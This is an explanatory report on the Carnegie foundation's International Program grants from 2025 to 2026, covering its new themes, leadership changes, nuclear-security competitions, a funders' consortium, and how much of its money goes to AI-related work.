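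Work on China fared much better. Eleven substantial grants on China and its relations with the United States totaled about $7.3 million, and none was final. The Council on Foreign Relations, for instance, received $1 million to use a language model to translate millions of pages of Chinese documents. The three grants for peacebuilding in Africa, worth $3.45 million, were not final either.

Del Rosso's work with universities lost the most. While he was vice president, the foundation made final grants of $1 million to the Bridging the Gap project, $500,000 to a related project on the ethics of advising governments, and $300,000 to Good Authority, the successor to The Monkey Cage. Bridging the Gap told its subscribers that the foundation would "renew its funding" for 2026 and 2027. The project has another funder for its activities at American University, but its work at the University of Denver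 will need new money after 2027.

A "final" grant does not always end the relationship. In March 2026 the trustees gave the Kennan Institute another $500,000. The Trump administration's cost-cutting had meanwhile hit its parent, the Wilson Center, which may explain the exception. The full list of grants from that meeting shows that much of the older work survived (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026). Eight grants on Russia, China and Korea totaled $4.9 million. Only two grants, totaling $3.8 million, plainly matched the new themes of migration and non-state actors. One went to Carleton University for work on migration in Africa, the other to the Christchurch Call Foundation to counter terrorist content online.

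The foundation also continued to fund work on the Middle East. In June 2026 the trustees approved $1.5 million for the Carnegie Endowment's work on the region, according to the Andrew Carnegie Foundation (2026). The Endowment's Russia center had received $1 million in March. On both regions, the foundation was ending support for university projects while funding a large think tank's work. China was an exception, since Columbia and the University of California San Diego also received grants for work on it in March.

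### Where nuclear weapons fit

The word "nuclear" does not appear in the announcement of October 2025, and "strategic threats" is the nearest phrase. Later official texts place the nuclear work in different positions:

- In early 2026 the advertisement for Del Rosso's successor, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Vice President, International Program*, listed the three themes and added a "long-time commitment" to nuclear security and African higher education.
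- On 29 January 2026 Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) described nuclear security as part of an International Program made up of the three areas.
- On 4 May 2026 Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Jonathan Tepperman Named Vice President, International Program* (2026) described nuclear risk as one of two "longstanding areas" that the program also supports.
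- In July 2026 another job advertisement, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Program Officer, International Program* (2026), put "nuclear and technology-driven risks" under preventing and managing conflict.

By October 2026, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's web page for the program, *A More Peaceful World*, again omitted nuclear weapons from its description of the program, although it promoted an article about finding them in satellite images.

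The difference could affect funding. If nuclear security is part of preventing and managing conflict, it competes with mediation and peacebuilding for the same money. If it is separate from the three areas, it has its own claim to funding. The foundation has not published a budget for each area, so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applies. Its actions suggest that the nuclear work was never in doubt. It awarded $8.2 million in nuclear grants three months after announcing a strategy that did not mention them, and in the July advertisement it strongly preferred candidates who knew about nuclear security, arms control, emerging technologies or Asia. Support for individual grantees was less certain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative received a final $1 million in core support for its nuclear program in 2024–25, though this does not rule out later grants for particular projects.

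### A new vice president

The International Program had no permanent head for six weeks after Del Rosso left, until Jonathan Tepperman took over on 13 May 2026. Tepperman had edited *Foreign Policy* magazine and *The Catalyst*, a journal of the George W. Bush Institute, and had been managing editor of *Foreign Affairs*. He also wrote *The Fix* (2016), a book about countries that used crises to solve hard problems. He is the program's first vice president from outside the foundation, since Arsenian and Del Rosso had both spent decades on its staff before they got the job.

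The foundation had advertised for someone who could raise its public profile, wrote exceptionally well and had a deep respect for "bipartisanship and political centrism", at a salary of $385,000 to $415,000. Tepperman's career suits that description better than it suits managing grants. His official biography, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Jonathan Tepperman*, mentions no earlier post in philanthropy or government.

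His budget has grown from about $60 million in 2024 to more than $70 million a year, nearly a third of what the foundation planned to give away in fiscal 2026. Both totals include funding for the African universities, so they do not show how much of the increase went to peace and security.

Tepperman has said little in public about his plans. When he was appointed, he spoke only of helping to shape the foundation's "next chapter". In July he called for "renewed investment in peacebuilding and new thinking about how to avoid war". His job was to "refine and implement" a strategy that already had its three themes, so he had more freedom to choose methods than subjects.

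Randy Flay, who joined as a program director in 2025, has the field experience that Tepperman lacks. He was previously acting director of the Office of Transition Initiatives at USAID, the American aid agency, where he oversaw $250 million of work in 17 fragile or war-torn countries, according to the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Randolph B. Flay*. He also led American programs in Pakistan and helped write a plan for stabilising Syria.

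The new team replaced people with long experience of the program. Patricia Nicholas left in 2025 after more than forty years in the foundation's international work. She, Arsenian and Del Rosso had made up three-quarters of the program's staff in 1999, and all three left within about fifteen months.

### Does the program still rely on scholarship?

The two open competitions held since October 2025 are the best guide to what the foundation now wants. The first, on migration and non-state actors, offered grants of $1 million to $3 million. Applicants could propose pure research if they showed "a clear pathway to application or influence". Of more than 400 proposals, twelve (under 3 percent) won, sharing $19.4 million, according to *More than $19 Million in Grants from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (Crooks, July 2026).

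Four of the winners were universities, and they received about a third of the money, mostly to build things that other people would use:

- Cornell, an early-warning system for how armed groups in Africa learn to make and use drones
- Northwestern, an AI-powered map of safe routes for civilians fleeing violence in the Sahel
- Yale, a satellite-based system for tracking displaced people
- Chicago, a laboratory that studies organised crime in cities such as Medellín and helps city governments to reduce it

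Another winner, Inter Mediate, raises a question of governance because Richardson's official biography lists her as one of its trustees. The London organisation, which works with governments and the leaders of armed groups, received $1.5 million. It had also received $400,000 for nuclear diplomacy in January. Neither grant announcement mentions her trusteeship or whether she took part in the decision.

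The second competition opened on 12 October 2026, with grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million lasting one to three years. It covers peacebuilding and mediation, from formal diplomacy to grassroots dialogue, in any region where there is "a genuine window of opportunity". The foundation prefers cases in which the United States is a central party, and it will consider untested ideas from organisations with a strong record. The Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *International Program Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes academic research but welcomes "action-oriented" research with a clear connection to policymakers and practitioners. It also asks for a theory of change, which explains how the work is supposed to reduce violence.

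Two of the foundation's favourite success stories illustrate how far this departs from past practice. *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, the Harvard report behind the Nunn-Lugar program, dealt with an immediate danger and had readers in the Senate, so similar research could probably still qualify. Gunnar Myrdal's study of race took ten years to have much effect and almost certainly could not qualify now. The foundation concedes in its call that successful work takes many years, but applicants must still name an intended impact, such as evidence that their findings reached and affected an audience. This requirement rules out the slow, general scholarship that Del Rosso had defended.

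However, the exclusion applies to only one competition, and the program still states on its web page that "we fund academic research". Richardson has also funded scholars through other parts of the foundation. In June 2026 the foundation widened its fellowships on polarization to include research on other countries and committed up to $18 million over three years, or as much as $6 million a year. By comparison, the Bridging the Gap subprogram averaged less than $2 million a year between 2005 and 2023.

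## How did artificial intelligence enter the strategy alongside nuclear security?

Most of the program's work on the dangers of artificial intelligence concerns nuclear weapons. The foundation held open competitions in 2015, 2019 and 2025 for research on how new technologies might change the risk of nuclear war. AI was absent from the 2015 competition, appeared in the 2019 one and was one of four technologies named in 2025.

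### The competitions of 2015 and 2019

In October 2015 six teams won up to $500,000 each, $3 million in all, for two years of research. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants* (2015) gives cyberspace and hypersonic flight as examples of the technologies they would study. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight, so a defender cannot easily tell where they will land. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied how to keep such missiles from spreading. Georgia Tech worked through scenarios in which a cyber conflict escalates, and King's College London examined missile defence. Carl Robichaud, who then ran the nuclear grants, gave a longer list of worrying technologies in Inside Philanthropy's *Can Nukes Get Any Scarier?*, which included precise conventional weapons and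 weapons in space but not AI.

Robichaud wanted the research to use unclassified information so that anyone could check and dispute the results. But researchers without security clearances cannot see how a country's real warning and command systems work, so they have to guess at some of what matters most.

AI entered the strategy in September 2018 with a two-year grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), according to *Center for a New American Security*, Carnegie Corporation of New York's list of grants to the think tank. The grant, which was not for nuclear work, paid for CNAS to bring together academics, business people and policy experts and lay the foundations for a new field, AI and international security. The foundation assumed that armed forces would inevitably use AI, despite calls from prominent scientists not to militarise it. CNAS's later AI grants were narrower.

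The second competition ended in December 2019 with eight grants worth $3.13 million, chosen from 50 proposals. *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security* (Ford, 2019) listed AI alongside cyberwarfare, precision targeting, drones and hypersonic missiles. Two of the grants dealt directly with AI. The Australian National University received $450,000 to study how AI and networked sensors are changing submarine detection. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received $400,000 to study whether machine learning and autonomous systems could start a new kind of arms race. These two grants made up 27 percent of the total. The largest grant, $500,000, went to the University of California, Berkeley, for games in which experts and students faced decisions about using small, precise nuclear weapons.

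### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

One danger is that artificial intelligence could speed up a nuclear crisis. A leader who hears that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond. Software that sorts the evidence quickly could leave more of that time for thought, but if the other side's forces also act faster, each government has a reason to automate more of its own response. Robichaud said in 2019 that cyberattacks, machine learning and better surveillance had "compressed decision-making time". Hamburg already feared in 1983 that governments would leave the decision to launch to computers.

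A warning system can also be wrong. Machine learning systems learn from examples, but no country has ever attacked another with nuclear-armed missiles, so developers must train a warning system partly on simulations. It may then fail in situations the simulations left out, and its operators may trust it anyway.

AI might also expose weapons that countries have hidden. Deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack, which is why several states keep some of their missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. AI could search satellite images and sonar recordings for these submarines and launchers far faster than human analysts can. A government that thought its launchers had been found might fire early in a crisis, or build more weapons in advance, even if it were wrong.

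The same satellites and communication networks can serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If one country attacks them to win a conventional battle, the other may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment called this problem "entanglement" in its winning 2015 project. AI could make it worse because a system built to track conventional forces may also track nuclear ones.

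The foundation has also funded talks on these dangers. In September 2021 it gave CNAS a grant to hold Track II dialogues among experts from states with nuclear weapons. The experts were to draft agreements on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches and on preventing clashes between autonomous systems from escalating. A second grant in 2023 continued the talks with American, European, Russian and Chinese experts. By 2024 the stated aim was a shared glossary, which is more modest than draft agreements, though a treaty would need agreed definitions of terms such as "autonomous".

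### The 2025 competition

The third request for proposals opened in January 2025 and covered AI, outer space, cyberspace and quantum technology. Carnegie asked how these technologies change old ideas about deterrence, whether they make nuclear crises more or less likely, and whether they help or hinder future arms control agreements. In October seven organisations won between $300,000 and $500,000 each, $3.21 million in all, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

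Only one of the seven grants has AI in its stated purpose. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, received $500,000 to write safety recommendations for the use of AI in nuclear operations. Military officials had begun to call publicly for such use, while most research had produced only vague advice. The association and its partners, the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, will test their ideas in roundtables and tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis.

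Several other projects include AI among a group of technologies. Princeton University will assess whether AI, space-based sensors, quantum detectors and missile defences can find or destroy nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists will study the same question for launchers on land and at sea. The Rhode Island School of Design will run immersive simulations of nuclear crises, varying the participants' experience and the technologies to see how decisions change. The remaining two projects, worth $710,000, are about space.

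RAND's project examines whether AI, sensors, cyber capabilities and advanced conventional weapons could perform some of the functions of nuclear weapons, so that the United States need not match China's build-up with a large one of its own. RAND will also compare the costs, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's annual report. The question is useful, but the answer may conflict with the work at Princeton. Sensors and precise missiles that let the United States rely on fewer warheads could also threaten China's hidden launchers, and China might respond by building more launchers.

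### Fewer funders, and a consortium

In 2015 Carnegie was one of three big private funders of nuclear work, along with the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations. Hewlett was already leaving the field and building up a program on cybersecurity, and MacArthur later left as well. Hewlett has since started a program on the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100M Initiative Targeting AI, Biotechnology and Quantum Security*. Carnegie instead studied many of the same technologies as part of its nuclear work.

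Richardson responded to the shortage of money on 22 April 2025, in a speech at the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy conference. She committed the foundation to further nuclear funding and announced a consortium of private funders with pledges of up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from the foundation. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), she says that the risks of proliferation "have never been higher", a bold claim given the risks that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. She hoped to attract donors concerned with existential threats and emerging technologies as well as traditional supporters of peace work, so AI was partly a way to bring new money into a field that was unpopular with donors.

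The first partners fitted that plan. They were Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Founders Pledge and Longview also fund work on AI safety, and Robichaud now directs Longview's nuclear program. PAX sapiens runs the Open Nuclear Network, which studies nuclear risks using public information. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, joined in January 2026. Its interests include military uses of AI, according to its *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*.

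The consortium's members review proposals together, but each decides what to fund and issues its own grants. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* reports that proposals with several backers can receive matching support. The $10.2 million in pledges was a non-binding upper limit.

The new funders will want to know what their money achieves. James McKeon, who manages the foundation's nuclear grants, told Axios that one could call it "a success every single day that a nuclear weapon is not used". He immediately added that the foundation wanted to be more specific, and described success as long-term investment. That measures what a funder contributes but doesn't show whether it lowers the risk of war, and nobody can observe the wars that a grant prevented.

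Carnegie Corporation of New York published the consortium's first call in June 2025, offering $50,000 to $750,000 for projects of up to two years. The first of its five subjects was AI, space, cyber and quantum, and the others were arms control, open-source information, training and crisis management. The call drew nearly 500 applications, about ten times as many as the competitions of 2015 and 2019, although it covered a much wider range of subjects. Twelve projects won a total of $5.44 million, according to the Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

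In this round, three projects on nuclear weapons or nuclear escalation in orbit received a quarter of the money, while no project had AI in its title. One project from the University of Pennsylvania was about "emerging technologies" and competition between the United States and China.

### The grants of January 2026

On 29 January 2026, the day the consortium named its winners, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced 20 nuclear grants worth $8.23 million. It had chosen twelve of them itself, and the other eight came from the consortium's call. The list of grants that the foundation's trustees approved in December 2025 includes those eight for the same amounts (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025), so the foundation is paying the whole $8.23 million itself.

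The two announcements list different amounts for some projects because the consortium's figures include money from other funders. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, is getting $600,000, including $400,000 from the foundation, to study whether inspectors could detect a nuclear warhead in orbit. The foundation provided $2.99 million, or 55 percent, of the consortium's first round. If this counts towards its pledge of $4 million, the foundation has about $1 million left for the second round.

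Two of the 20 grants mention AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, received $400,000 over two years for the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which will train 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear experts a year through intensive courses in Silicon Valley, seminars and mentored research projects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* explains that most nuclear experts outside government know too little about AI to judge how it will affect deterrence and arms control. The grant comes to roughly $7,000 to $8,000 per person, which is cheap if the training works. AI is changing so quickly that the technical part of the course may soon be out of date, but the research projects and contacts with AI specialists may stay useful for longer.

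The other grant, of $450,000, went to Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation. It and the company CulturePulse will build a computer model of societies in which many AI agents interact, and use the model to study how a crisis might escalate and which steps might calm it. The foundation is the only member of the consortium backing this project. Diplomats could use the model to find options they have overlooked. Testing its predictions will be difficult, because there have been few nuclear crises to compare them with.

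The consortium opened a second call in April 2026, with grants of up to $1 million for as long as three years. AI is now part of a broad area on escalation and crises, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) mentions its entanglement with nuclear, space and cyber systems. Applicants in another area, monitoring, had to explain why greater transparency would reduce nuclear risk and not accidentally increase it. This condition is sensible because the same satellite images that help outsiders verify a treaty might help an enemy find a launcher. Applications closed on 29 May, and the consortium expected to announce its decisions in late fall or winter. By early December it had not named any winners.

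### How much of the money is for AI?

The foundation announced $11.44 million in nuclear grants in October 2025 and January 2026. Grants whose stated purpose names AI come to $1.35 million: $500,000 for the Arms Control Association, $400,000 for the accelerator and $450,000 for Search for Common Ground. That is about 12 percent. The figure depends heavily on what one counts:

| What counts as AI work | Total | Share of $11.44 million |
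|---|---|---|
| AI as the subject (Arms Control Association, accelerator) | $0.90 million | 8% |
| Also AI as a tool (Search for Common Ground) | $1.35 million | 12% |
| Also grants whose full descriptions name AI (RAND, Princeton) | $2.35 million | 21% |
| Also grants on "emerging technologies" in general (Federation of American Scientists, Rhode Island School of Design) | $3.35 million | 29% |

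The 12 percent is probably too low. The short description of Princeton's grant, for example, mentions only "emerging technologies," but Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Program on Science and Global Security Secures $500K Grant* lists AI first among the technologies the university will study. However, the last two rows count each grant in full, though AI is only part of the work. A fair estimate is between an eighth and a fifth.

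These totals leave out nuclear grants made outside the two announcements. In September 2025 the trustees also approved $500,000 for the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies how AI, space systems and advanced materials affect nuclear security. Most of the nuclear money still goes to older concerns such as arms control, talks with Russia and training young specialists.

### AI and quantum grants outside the nuclear work

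The foundation has spent more on AI outside its nuclear work than within it, at least recently. Two of the outside grants support the study of AI in African universities and belong to the foundation's work on higher education, not to peace and security. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) lists $900,000 for a research network in Nairobi to build AI expertise and $895,000 for a Michigan State University project that includes a doctoral program in AI. The total outside nuclear work is about $4.3 million, about three times the $1.35 million above, when these two grants are combined with the $1 million Chinese translation project at the Council on Foreign Relations, the $1.2 million for Northwestern's map of safe routes for civilians, and a $300,000 dialogue on technology with China.

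In most of these projects AI is a tool or a subject for students, but the dialogue with China treats it as a matter of foreign policy. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is using the grant to send American experts to meet Chinese technology companies and research institutes. Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, leads the delegation. It will discuss AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and robotics, then brief officials in Washington, who have little direct knowledge of what Chinese firms can do. The company visits may correct some crude assumptions, though they will not reveal military secrets.

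Del Rosso personally championed quantum technology. In 2016 he flew to Australia for a symposium of Project Q, a University of Sydney program that brought physicists together with diplomats, soldiers, philosophers and artists. The foundation paid for later meetings too. The meetings led to a book, and the foundation published an extract from it by Del Rosso (2022) in *Making the Case for Quantum International Relations*. He describes his conversion in religious terms and admits that much of what people say about quantum computing is hype.

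The project combined practical questions about quantum technology with a very different subject, a theory that ideas from quantum physics could explain world politics. The practical questions arose because quantum computers might break today's codes and quantum sensors might detect stealthy aircraft or submarines. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist who co-edited the book, has suggested that human beings are "walking wave functions". Most of his colleagues are unconvinced, but the practical questions do not depend on whether he is right.

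Del Rosso urged other foundations to join in, in 2017 and again in 2018, but without success. He thought one reason was that quantum technology has no equivalent of the mushroom cloud, whereas people can at least picture AI as a thinking robot. The foundation's own spending on quantum remained modest. Its work on the practical side of quantum outlasted its work on the theory, continuing with a 2022 grant to CNAS for research on American quantum strategy and then the 2025 competition.

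### AI alignment and general AI governance

The foundation does not appear to fund research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or work on general AI governance (rules for how companies and governments develop and use AI). The trustees approved 242 grants worth $193.9 million at four meetings between September 2025 and June 2026. None of the short grant descriptions mentions either subject, including those in the March and June 2026 lists from Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. Some organisations that receive general support may spend part of it on such work. The closest match is the Arms Control Association's project, which has an alignment group as a partner but deals only with nuclear operations.

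The Carnegie Endowment, by contrast, researches AI governance, and the foundation supports the Endowment's nuclear program. But Good Ventures, not the foundation, funded one of the Endowment's main AI projects, on international governance and the leading AI companies. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) records a grant of $443,732 in April 2025, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.
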